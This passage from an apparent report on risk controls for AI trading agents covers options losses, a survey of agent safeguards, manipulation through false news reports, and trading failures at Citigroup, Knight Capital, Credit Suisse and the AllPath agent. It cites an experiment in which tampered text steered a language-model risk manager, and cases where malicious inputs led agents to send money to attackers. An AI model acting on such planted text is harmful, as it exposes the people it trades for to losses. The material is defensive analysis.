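If the share price ends below $95, the trader has to buy shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. That costs $5 per share, less the $1 received, so the trader can lose at most $400 per contract. Without the $95 put, the loss keeps growing as the share price falls. If the price reaches zero, the trader pays $100 for a worthless share and loses $99 after counting the $1 received, or $9,900 per contract.

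| Share price at expiry | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $60 | −$400 | −$3,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The results in the last column are slightly too low because they leave out the price of the missing put, which the trader would save. With that saving, the unprotected position does slightly better than the protected one at any price above $95, so the danger would not show in its profits.

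Suppose the example fund keeps its current holdings and sells 3,000 of these spreads, and the share falls by 40% along with the market in Scenario A. At expiry, the fund's stress loss would be 18.7% with the protective puts and 29.2% without them. A cap on the number of contracts sold would treat the two trades alike. Selling a call without protection is even worse, because the loss grows with the share price, which can rise without limit.

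Wang and Saxena argue that the text that leads an agent to drop the protective option can be entirely true, since such options usually do expire worthless. A fact-checker would then find no errors. They did not test this on a running agent.

### What protection do options agents have?

To find out how many agents could stop such an order, Wang and Saxena screened 765 code repositories on GitHub and read brokers' documentation and academic papers. They scored 26 systems, including all eight broker interfaces they found:

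| Finding | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can trade without mandatory human approval | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26, including 6 of 8 broker interfaces |
| Enforce a limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Compute and enforce a maximum loss before entry | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Authenticate text sources or cross-check market data | 0 of 26 |

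Even the ten systems with a limit outside the model may have less protection than it seems, and four of them can still reach an unbounded loss. Mandatory human approval counts as such a limit, which is apparently why Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualify. But a customer asked to approve the sale of a put may take it for a routine trade that earns a premium and not notice that the protective put is missing.

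A documented limit may also not apply to options. Webull's server had caps on order value and size, but the code that validated option orders never used them.

One of the two best-protected systems was alpaca-options-agent, a hackathon project with no GitHub stars. It enforces eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three. An ordinary program first selects trades that satisfy its risk rules, and the language model can only veto them. Someone who manipulates the model can therefore block a good trade but can't force a forbidden one. The project also sends both halves of a spread as a single order.

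The study scores systems on their documented designs, not on observed attacks. A running service may have undocumented safeguards, or documented ones that are switched off. One researcher did the scoring with help from language models, and nobody repeated it independently. Nine of the 26 systems were chosen for their variety, so the totals don't represent options agents in general. The entry for Interactive Brokers covers the service in which customers submit each order, not the automatic one launched on 21 October.

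Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. Na and colleagues, however, cite six-figure losses by other agents that controlled live accounts, including cases where malicious inputs led an agent to transfer money to an attacker.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the manipulation

A check on the order only has to calculate what the order could cost, whatever the reason for it, so unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting that something is wrong with a report.

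For options, the most useful calculation is the maximum loss on the whole position after the trade. Suppose the fund holds the spread and the agent proposes selling the $95 put. On its own, the order looks like the sale of something the fund owns. But it would raise the maximum loss per contract from $400 to almost $9,900, which a check of the whole position would catch.

Wang and Saxena also recommend calculating the loss on each option separately, because one half of a spread may trade before the other. Taken literally, this would block every spread that includes a sold call, since a sold call on its own has no maximum loss. Where the broker supports it, sending both halves as a single order avoids the risk of one trading without the other.

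A maximum-loss limit can't prevent a series of bad trades that each stay below it, unless it also covers their combined loss. It also does little for ordinary shares, which can always lose their full value. A stress-loss limit works better for shares but misses losses that occur only outside the scenario set.

#### Independent prices and holdings

The check should get the fund's holdings directly from the fund's broker or custodian (the bank that keeps its assets) and get prices from a different supplier than the agent uses. The agent must not be able to alter either connection. If the check's data and the agent's data differ by more than a set tolerance, the check blocks the list until someone finds out why. In the example of the false record, the custodian would report $10m of technology shares and the list would fail.

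Two suppliers are not enough if both resell the same feed. Options also need an expected volatility figure as well as a second share price, because their value depends on both. The check should calculate expected volatility from quoted option prices and ignore any figure in a news item or an agent's message. Only three of the 26 options systems enforce something similar.

Independent data can't expose a false story that contains no wrong prices or holdings. It also can't expose every false story that moves prices. When a false story made the S&P 500 fall in April 2013, the fall was real, so two accurate price feeds would have agreed. A strict tolerance may also block a sale that the fund urgently needs, because prices from different suppliers can diverge briefly in a fast market.

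#### Limits the model cannot edit

Limits should be in a separate program, and the agent should have no password or tool that can change them. Persuasive text has no effect on a program that compares 26% with a 25% limit, but using another language model as the final check is risky. In an experiment by Na and colleagues, the last agent in the team was a language model acting as risk manager. When the researchers tampered with the text it received, it made the attacker's chosen decision in 95% to 99% of the cases where it would otherwise have decided differently. The attack required access to the pipeline, so someone who can only post online could not carry it out.

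The firm can also limit how much the agent trades on unconfirmed news. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so that no single unverified report can move more than a set share of the portfolio. In their simulation, one false report typically made the agent commit about 80% of its buying power.

If the example fund capped such trades at $2m a day, a false report could trigger at most $2m of them before the next day. But buying $15m of technology would take eight days even if the news were true. The cap also wouldn't stop an attacker who kept up the false story for a week.

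#### Restricted instruments

A firm can give the agent a whitelist that excludes instruments with unlimited potential losses. A broker can block these instruments for all its customers. Robinhood and Alpaca, for example, don't allow agents to sell uncovered options, which are options sold without holding the shares, cash or another option to meet the obligation.

However, the ban wouldn't necessarily prevent the $9,900 loss. An account with $10,000 in cash could still sell the $100 put on its own, because the cash covers buying the shares. Both brokers permit that trade. The ban ensures that the account can pay and rules out unlimited losses, but the fund would still need a separate limit on maximum loss.

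#### A poor trade within every limit

None of these defences would stop an agent from making a bad but permitted trade. Suppose a false report about a new product leads the example fund's agent to move $15m from broad equities into technology. As the previous section showed, this trade passes every check, even with accurate prices and holdings. If the technology shares fall by 10% when the truth emerges and nothing else moves, the fund loses $1.5m on the purchase.

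A false report can also stop the agent from trading. In some of Wang and Saxena's tests, false bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase. A pre-trade check can't catch this because there is no order to check. The firm could detect it only by comparing the agent's decisions with those of a second model that uses different sources.

Requiring confirmation from an independent news source would prevent some of these mistakes. Wang and Saxena recommend this but haven't tested it. The sources would have to get their information separately, since several websites may repeat the same false post. Waiting for confirmation would also slow the agent's reaction to real news, and reacting quickly is often the reason for using an agent.

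## Why do breaches still get through when checks exist?

Many breaches get through even though nobody manipulated the inputs. A check tests one portfolio at one moment, and the fund may hold a different portfolio by the time its orders have traded. Even when the result is right, staff may override it or never see it.

### Two lists that pass separately

Suppose two models trade for the example fund, and each proposes moving $7.5m from Treasuries to technology. The software tests each list separately against the current holdings. Either list alone would raise the loss in Scenario A from 17.5% to 22.0%, so both pass. Together they would move $15m and raise the loss to 26.5%, which breaches the 25% limit.

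Counting unfilled orders prevents this only if the first list has already become orders when the software checks the second. A list waiting for a manager's approval hasn't become orders yet, and two agents can submit lists within the same second.

A firm can close this gap by having the software reserve the part of each limit that a list will use when that list passes. The fund starts with 7.5 percentage points of room in Scenario A, and the software reserves 4.5 for the first list. The second list also needs 4.5, but only 3 remain, so the software rejects it or scales it down to $5m.

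The software must check the room left under the limit and reserve it in one step that no other program can interrupt. Otherwise it could find the same 7.5 points of room for both lists before reserving any for either. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related flaw in a trading agent. Two processes could claim the same order at once, so the agent could have executed it twice. A reviewer caught the flaw before release.

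If reservations are first come, first served, the fastest model gets the remaining capacity under the limit even if another model's trades are better. The firm could instead collect trade lists for a few minutes and test them together, or give each model a fixed share of the limit. With 3.75 points each, both models could move $6.25m without any coordination, but neither could use the other's unused share.

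Reservations also need an expiry time, or a list that nobody approves would block other lists indefinitely. Any approval has to expire with the reservation. Otherwise, the list could be executed after another list had used the capacity reserved for it.

### Portfolios that exist only during execution

A fund that buys before it sells can overdraw its cash, and it can also breach its stress-loss limit for a while. Suppose the example fund moves $15m from broad equities to technology, which is within all its limits once both trades are done. The table shows its position if trading stopped at different points:

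| Trades completed | Cash | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | 17.5% | 22.55% |
| Purchase only | −$10m | 24.25% | 27.5% |
| Purchase and half of the sale | −$2.5m | 21.25% | 26.0% |
| Both | $5m | 18.25% | 24.5% |
| Sale only | $20m | 11.5% | 19.55% |

With only the purchase complete, the fund would lose 27.5% in Scenario B. Nobody tested that portfolio because it wasn't the one proposed. Selling first keeps the fund within its limits throughout, but the fund misses any rise in share prices before it buys.

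A list of 20 orders can stop at more than a million combinations of filled and unfilled orders. The software doesn't have to test them all. For plain shares and bonds, the worst case in a scenario is that only the orders that increase the loss go through:

worst loss during execution = current loss + the sum of the increases from orders that raise it.

In Scenario B, the purchase adds 4.95 points and the sale subtracts 3, so the worst loss is 22.55% + 4.95%, or 27.5%. The software has to repeat the calculation for each scenario, because the same order can raise the loss in one scenario and lower it in another.

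Rejecting every list with a bad worst case would block many reasonable ones. The execution program can instead limit how far purchases run ahead of sales. The cash limit alone would let purchases run $3m ahead. But if the purchase were complete and $3m of broad equities remained unsold, the fund would lose 25.1% in Scenario B, so purchases can't be more than $2.5m ahead of sales at that point.

Technical faults can leave linked trades half-finished for much longer than slow markets do. In Zhang's system, a program needed to close options positions was unavailable for two and a half hours. The agent had already sold the related shares, and it failed 18 times before the options trades went through.

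### Checking again before the order goes out

Prices, holdings and limits can all change while a proposal waits for approval. When Zhang's agent needed a person's approval to change its trading strategies, the median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours.

The system therefore recalculates a proposal's changes when the operator opens it, and does not apply them if the underlying strategy file has changed at all. In an earlier draft of the code, approving an old proposal could have reversed a newer one that had tightened a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level.

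The software can rerun the tests just before sending the orders and require a new approval only if the list now fails or its results have changed by more than a set amount. Requiring that nothing has changed would be too strict for a trade list, because prices move every second.

The software can also rerun the tests before each child order, since the calculation takes almost no time. Deciding what to do if a test fails halfway is harder, because stopping everything would leave the fund with a portfolio nobody chose. A sensible rule is to hold back the orders that increase the loss and let the others continue. Zhang's system exempts trades that close an options position from its caps on order value, because a block could trap the operator in a losing position.

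### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58m of European shares but entered an order to sell $444bn. Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain how the order got past the checks.

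The trader was hedging a client's trade. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed 58 million directly into the order system, using the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader then looked at a field that should have displayed the total value. Its price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58m. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

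At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the PRA counted 65 as hard blocks and the rest as soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. The most useful warning, that the basket was worth more than $100m, was at the bottom of the list. It didn't give the basket's total value because the system couldn't calculate it with price data missing.

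A second pop-up then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196bn. The trader clicked "OK".

The hard blocks applied only to individual orders, with limits of $2bn and 200 million shares. The basket contained 349 orders worth about $1.3bn on average, so many were below both limits. The average order should have been worth about $166,000, so the $2bn limit allowed it to reach 12,000 times its intended size. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none.

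The FCA's notice gives the value that remained at each stage:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163bn |

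The FCA (2024) reported in its press release that Citigroup's controls had blocked $255bn. This total is the $248bn stopped by the hard blocks plus the $7bn refused at the next stage.

The execution algorithm was set to spread the sale over the day, which limited the damage. It sold $1.4bn of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m.

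An old change to a threshold made the loss worse. The trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because of volatile markets at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

The staff who monitored trading didn't stop the sale either. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Software used by another team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader discovered the error at 09:07, when a risk report showed a growing short position instead of the expected long one, and cancelled the order three minutes later. The other team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after that.

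### Why more warnings can make a check weaker

The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. But 711 warnings, shown 18 lines at a time, fill 40 screens, and a trader who had to scroll through them all would probably learn to do it without reading. A single line comparing the basket's total value with the desk's usual basket size would be more useful.

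False alarms make this problem worse. In November 2020, another Citigroup trader closed a warning that turned out to matter. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

A firm can check whether a soft block still works by counting how often traders override it. If they override it 99 times out of 100, they have probably stopped reading it, and the firm should change the threshold or make it a hard block. According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors reported in 2020 that managers weren't monitoring soft-block overrides.

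After a trader mistakenly entered a $444bn basket, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4bn and reduced the limit for each order to $250m. The block would have stopped that basket, but a trader who meant to sell $58m could still enter one 60 times too large, at about $3.5bn, without triggering it. Catching smaller mistakes would require a lower limit for each desk or client, which would also block more genuine orders.

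The two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6m, according to the Bank of England, which includes the PRA.

### Knight Capital: an error after the checks

Citigroup's order was wrong when the trader entered it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a different failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The customers' orders were correct, and the error arose after most of the checks.

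Knight used a program called a router to split parent orders into child orders. Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, certain new orders activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares and didn't retest the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

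Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5bn long and $3.15bn short, and it lost more than $460m. It later paid $12m to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but most of them came before the router. A check after the router could have compared the child orders with their parent:

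shares already traded + unfilled child orders + new child order ≤ size of the parent order.

If the example fund splits its purchase of 60,000 technology shares into 120 child orders of 500, this check will stop any 121st order. Knight's router did not make this comparison. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

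Staff also missed several signs of the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2m limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop new orders. The main monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, so users had to know the limits already. Knight's position limits also didn't count unfilled orders.

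Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for when to do this.

A working check can also stop without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup turned off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug also turned off the check for duplicate orders. That May, Citigroup generated more than a million child orders from a single client order, at about 600 a second. According to the PRA, the monitoring staff had no warning because the disabled check produced no alerts. A firm can detect such a failure by regularly sending a test order that the check should reject.

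### Credit Suisse: a breach that staff tolerated

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5bn after Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm, defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation for the bank's board, found that its stress tests had revealed the danger eight months earlier.

Archegos used swaps to make large bets on a small number of shares. It paid Credit Suisse margin, but if the shares fell far enough and Archegos couldn't pay more, the bank would lose whatever the margin didn't cover.

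The bank's main stress test for Archegos assumed that shares would fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan. The limit on the projected loss, after subtracting margin, was $250m. The projected loss was $604m in mid-July 2020 and $828m a week later, and it stayed above the limit almost every week until Archegos defaulted.

In late August, the trading business asked to use a milder scenario for Archegos, with falls of 20% and 30%. It argued that Archegos mostly held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The independent risk department agreed, but the projected loss was still almost twice the limit. In early 2021, the risk department doubled the limit to $500m while lowering Archegos's credit rating.

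The milder scenario made each fall in share prices a third smaller. If the example fund also made every move in Scenario A a third smaller, the loss on the $15m technology list would drop from 26.5% to 17.7%, and the list would pass without any change to its trades.

Credit Suisse also had a $20m limit on a statistical estimate of how much it could lose if Archegos defaulted. In August 2020 the estimate was more than 25 times that limit. The bank had changed its calculation method in January, and errors in the results had led staff to distrust them. But the stress test showed the same problem, which weakened the case for disregarding the estimate.

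No hard block stopped Archegos from adding to its positions. Before each trade, the bank's traders checked whether the share was on a restricted list, but not whether the trade would breach Archegos's exposure limit. They relied on a separate team to manage that limit and didn't consult that team about every trade.

The bank also had a backlog of breaches. In October 2020, its auditors reported 180 breaches caused by trading or collateral that had been open for an average of 47 days, and 824 caused by market movements that had been open for an average of 100 days. A new breach would have been easy to overlook among so many.

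A Credit Suisse committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for correcting the breaches, and didn't discuss the client again until March 2021. Staff worried that demanding more margin would drive Archegos away. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid $2.4bn of surplus margin back to Archegos. The chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that Archegos had been discussed but not escalated, according to Fortune (2021).

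The stress test also understated the risk, because it moved all shares in a market by the same percentage. At the bank's request, Archegos sold share indices short, which reduced the calculated loss. Suppose a client holds $1bn of one media company's shares and has sold short $1bn of an index. If both fall by 30%, the client loses nothing. But if the media company falls by 50% and the index doesn't move, the client loses $500m.

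The existing test already showed a loss three times the limit, but no one decided to act on it. A more accurate test would only have shown a larger loss.

A hard block on new purchases would have helped only partly, because Archegos's existing positions also grew as share prices rose. The margin on its swaps stayed fixed in dollars, so it covered a shrinking share of those positions. Breaches like this can grow without any new order, so a firm needs to decide in advance who must act and by when. After the default, Credit Suisse introduced strict time limits for correcting breaches.

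### AllPath: an agent that revises its own rules

AllPath, the trading agent that Zhang built and operates, has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which trades simulated money at real market prices. Ordinary code compares prices with the rules in each strategy, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Each night a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and can propose changes to the rules, but it can't place orders.

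For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve these changes. The nightly review proposed six, and the operator approved four and vetoed two. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. The agent made 56 changes in this period, and the checks rejected none.

The checks confirm that a proposal starts from the current version of the strategy and gives the new version a higher number. They also prevent the agent from changing who must approve a strategy's trades or whether the strategy is active. These protections are useful because an agent that could grant itself permission to trade could avoid human approval. But the checks don't cover whether a new rule is a good idea, so the lack of rejections is weak evidence that the changes are good.

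Both vetoed proposals had also passed the code checks. After semiconductor shares rose above the strategies' intended buying prices, the agent proposed buying near the higher prices. The operator considered the industry cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so it's unclear whether the vetoes helped.

During the automatic period, the agent added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. The agent had added four of those 11 in one night, applying the same kind of rule to four strategies. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong. Still, an active rule can trigger trades, so a review after eight days may come too late to prevent a loss.

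People approved most of what they reviewed. In the automatic period, changes proposed through the operator's chat with the agent still needed approval, and the operator approved 53 and rejected one. The operator may have paid too little attention, or the proposals may simply have reflected what the operator had asked for.

Some of the most serious failures passed every check:

- All four live strategies were marked as drafts for several days. The system therefore didn't monitor them and their stop-losses were inactive, but every page displayed them as normal. The operator eventually noticed, and the system now labels such strategies "not monitored".
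- The broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, which used up five rules that could each trigger only once, although the trades didn't exist. The operator found this by reading the log.
- One strategy had limits written as percentages, such as "less than 12", while the system stored weights as decimals, such as 0.2. The limits could never stop a purchase. The agent's nightly review found this error, and the operator approved the correction.

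With the same mistake, the example fund's check would compare a technology weight of 0.26 with a limit of 25 and pass the list. Running the check on a test portfolio with 26% in technology would reveal the error.

The study covers one operator, who also wrote it, and seven and a half weeks of trading without real money. The market changed between the two periods, so comparing them can't show whether human approval made the agent safer. The rule that would restore human approval after a large loss never took effect, and only 12 share orders went through the approval queue. The study is more useful as a record of failures that a simulation on past prices would miss.

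### Calculation, data, interface or authority?

These failures need different remedies, and a firm can test for each kind before it causes a loss:

| Source of the failure | Examples | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | AllPath's limits in the wrong units; Credit Suisse's equal falls for all shares in a market | Run portfolios with known correct results, including some that must fail |
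| Data | Two lists tested without each other; Citigroup's default price of −1; Knight's missing count of filled shares | Disconnect a price feed or submit two lists at once, and see whether the orders stop |
| Interface | Citigroup's 711 warnings; Knight's screen without limits; AllPath's unmonitored strategies | Enter a wrong order in a drill and time how long staff take to notice |
| Authority | Citigroup's soft blocks; Credit Suisse's milder scenario and higher limit | Count overrides, changes to limits and the age of open breaches |

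Some cases belong in more than one row. Citigroup's default price was a data failure, but it mattered because the trader relied on that field and was allowed to override the warnings. A hard block on the total value would have stopped the order despite both problems.

Few of these failures were calculation errors, so a more sophisticated stress test would have prevented very little of the damage. Fixing the data and the interface is mostly programming work. Controlling who can relax a limit is harder, because the people with that power may benefit from using it, as they did at Credit Suisse. They may also not know that they need permission. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in an automated quoting system without the required approval, including 31 increases. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval.

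The team whose trades are in breach therefore shouldn't be able to change the limit or the scenario. When someone else approves a change, the software can record the reason and calculate the loss under the old and new versions. At Credit Suisse, that would have kept the original stress loss visible after the switch to the milder scenario.

Firms should also test their trading systems together. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA concluded that following a trade through all of them could have exposed the gaps. The example fund would send a deliberately wrong trade list from the model through approval, order splitting and a simulated broker, with one price feed switched off and a second list arriving at the same time.

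## What do regulators require before a computer-generated order is sent?

Regulators impose three duties that a bad trade list could violate. Firms that send orders to the market have to stop erroneous ones, such as a $150m purchase that should have been $15m. Funds have to stay within their investment limits, so the example fund's manager must not let technology reach 26%. Some funds also have to estimate how much they would lose in a crisis. Only this last duty could reveal the 26.5% loss in Scenario A.

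| Duty | Main rules | Who has it | When the check has to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop erroneous orders | RTS 6 in the EU, Rule 15c3-5 in the US | The firm that sends the order to the market | Before every order |
| Stay within investment limits | Fund law, such as the 5/10/40 rule, and the mandate | The fund and its manager | Funds must comply at all times, and Luxembourg's regulator wants a check before each investment decision |
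| Estimate losses in a crisis | Rule 18f-4 in the US | US funds that use derivatives heavily enough | At least weekly |

Regulators' timing rules are strictest for erroneous orders, probably because these can hurt everyone else in the market, while a fund that loses 26.5% mostly hurts its own investors.

### When is a trade list "algorithmic trading" in the EU?

In the EU, the duty to stop erroneous orders comes from MiFID II, the main law on investment services. The details are in a technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how national regulators should apply both. The briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade checks, which regulators began because of the crash that Citigroup's mistaken order caused in 2022. Regulators found that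 most firms had such checks, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

The briefing is not binding. In its announcement, ESMA (2026) called it a tool to help national regulators supervise in the same way, and regulators don't have to explain why they depart from it. But RTS 6 is law, so a firm that disagrees with the briefing must still comply with RTS 6.

ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for how many shares. The definition covers automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio, but not software that only chooses the exchange.

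Trading can be algorithmic even if a person approves each order. The legal definition refers to "limited or no human intervention", so a firm could argue that it excludes trading where a trader authorises every order, but ESMA rejects this because the computer has still determined part of the order. If a program works out that the example fund should buy 60,000 technology shares, the order is algorithmic even if the manager approves it.

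A model that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either. For example, a model might report only that technology stocks look cheap, and the manager might decide alone to buy 60,000 shares. If a TWAP program then splits the purchase into 120 child orders, the trading is algorithmic because the program determines the size and timing of each order.

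The rules apply to investment firms, including brokers, and to some other companies that are members of an exchange. A company that manages only its own funds and trades through a broker is usually neither. In that case, the broker must stop erroneous orders, and the fund's manager remains responsible for complying with the investment limits.

### Which blocks are mandatory?

RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat before someone has to restart it. Firms must enforce these limits with hard blocks. In ESMA's view, neither a trader nor the trading desk may override a block, even with a third party's consent. Splitting a blocked order into smaller ones to get it through isn't acceptable either. Before changing a limit, the firm has to review it and involve its risk and compliance staff.

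The European Commission's standard allows firms to send a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, once the risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA wants firms to put the procedure in writing.

Soft blocks are optional, but ESMA strongly recommends them. They should have lower thresholds than the hard blocks and require the trader to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entry might not have prevented Citigroup's error, because the trader could easily have typed the same number into the wrong field again.

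ESMA also expects firms to limit the value or volume of the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. Suppose a broker caps every order at $20m. The example fund's $15m purchase passes, as does each $125,000 child order. If the execution program gets stuck in a loop, as Knight Capital's did, every extra child order passes too. A check on the running total is needed to detect that the fund has bought more than $15m.

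Firms set their own limits, but ESMA expects them to justify the method with data. They should consider the full range of signals that could reach the trading system, including those from generative AI. For instance, a sizing rule might be unable to propose more than $15m, but a language model could one day propose $150m, so a year of sensible orders from the model is weak evidence that a high cap is safe.

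Firms must test an algorithm again after a material change. ESMA suggests treating the retraining of a machine-learning model as such a change, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. By the same reasoning, firms would seem to need a new test when an AI company updates the language model behind an agent. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which will be difficult when an agent's stated reasons don't match its trades.

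The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements for now. According to ESMA, AI for algorithmic trading isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, although that list is reviewed annually. An agent that interacts directly with people may fall under the Act's transparency rules.

Firms that don't trade algorithmically don't have to set up the blocks in RTS 6. But under MiFID II's general requirements, ESMA expects them to prevent erroneous orders, for example by setting maximum order sizes, checking that the cash or shares are available, and warning about old data.

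### A stress test for computers

Article 10 of RTS 6 requires a yearly stress test, which measures the capacity of a firm's trading systems, not the losses of a portfolio. The firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and twice its highest trading volume over the same period.

A broker could pass this test on the day it receives the example list without anyone calculating the 26.5% loss. A fund told that a trading system "meets the regulatory stress-testing requirements" should therefore ask what the test measured.

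### The UK, and guidance for banks

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the FCA reviewed firms' algorithmic trading controls against it in 2025. In the version on its website, the FCA says that a firm should always be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. If several agents trade for one fund, each therefore needs its own identifier. The first chapter of the UK text, *General organisational requirements*, also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the algorithms.

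Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Knight Capital could have used a switch that did this, but it wouldn't have reversed the trades already executed.

UK and US supervisors have also issued guidance to banks on model risk. The guidance has long centred on independent validation, in which people who did not build a model test it. Validation matters as much for the model that estimates stress losses as for the one that proposes trades, since an error in either can let a dangerous list through.

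### The US rule for brokers

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It applies to brokers that trade securities directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue for matching orders), including when they let customers use their connection. Unlike RTS 6, it applies whether or not the trading is algorithmic, so brokers have to check orders that people type as well as orders from agents.

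*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject orders above a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Other controls must block trades in securities that the broker or customer is not allowed to trade, and keep unauthorised people out of the trading system.

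If the broker sets a $20m threshold for the example fund, the mistaken $150m purchase fails. But a $16m purchase that takes technology to 26% passes, because the threshold only protects the broker and the market from a customer who can't pay.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) discusses the requirement that these controls be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from someone else, but it has to set the thresholds itself. The main exception lets a broker assign some of the regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker. An agent's own dry run, or a promise from the company that developed the agent, therefore can't replace the broker's check.

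*Market Access Rule*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), lists recent failures by US brokers, which FINRA oversees under the SEC's supervision. Some brokers let an exchange set their financial thresholds without being involved themselves. Others relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, or left certain aggressively priced orders out of their price checks.

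### The US rule for funds with derivatives

Rule 18f-4 is the closest of these rules to the stress-loss test in the example. The version in force in July 2026, the eCFR's *Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*, covers mutual funds and other registered funds that use derivatives, except money market funds. Covered funds must calculate their VaR every business day, at the 99% confidence level over a 20-trading-day horizon, using at least three years of market data.

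The fund's VaR normally may not exceed 200% of the VaR of a reference portfolio, which can be an index or the fund's own holdings without the derivatives. If no suitable reference portfolio exists, the limit is 20% of the fund's net assets. Closed-end funds that have issued preferred shares have slightly higher limits.

The fund must also run a stress test at least weekly, using "extreme but plausible" market changes and accounting for correlations and the payments the fund would owe on its derivatives. The person in charge can't be one of the fund's portfolio managers. If several people share the role, portfolio managers can't be the majority. This restriction would have addressed part of the problem at Credit Suisse, where the trading business asked for a milder scenario, although the independent risk department there agreed to it.

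Suppose the example fund is a US mutual fund and gains its extra $15m of technology exposure through a total return swap. Its VaR without the swap is 5.9%, so the limit is 11.8%. Even if technology had a volatility of 25% a year and always moved in step with the rest of the fund, the swap would raise the VaR to only about 8.4%. The fund would pass easily, although it would lose 27.5% in Scenario B.

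The weekly stress test could reveal that loss, but the rule doesn't set a maximum loss. The fund has to choose its own thresholds and decide in advance what to do if it exceeds them. It also doesn't have to test before it trades. A fund that signs the swap on Monday and runs the test on Friday complies, even though a what-if test could have shown the same result before the trade.

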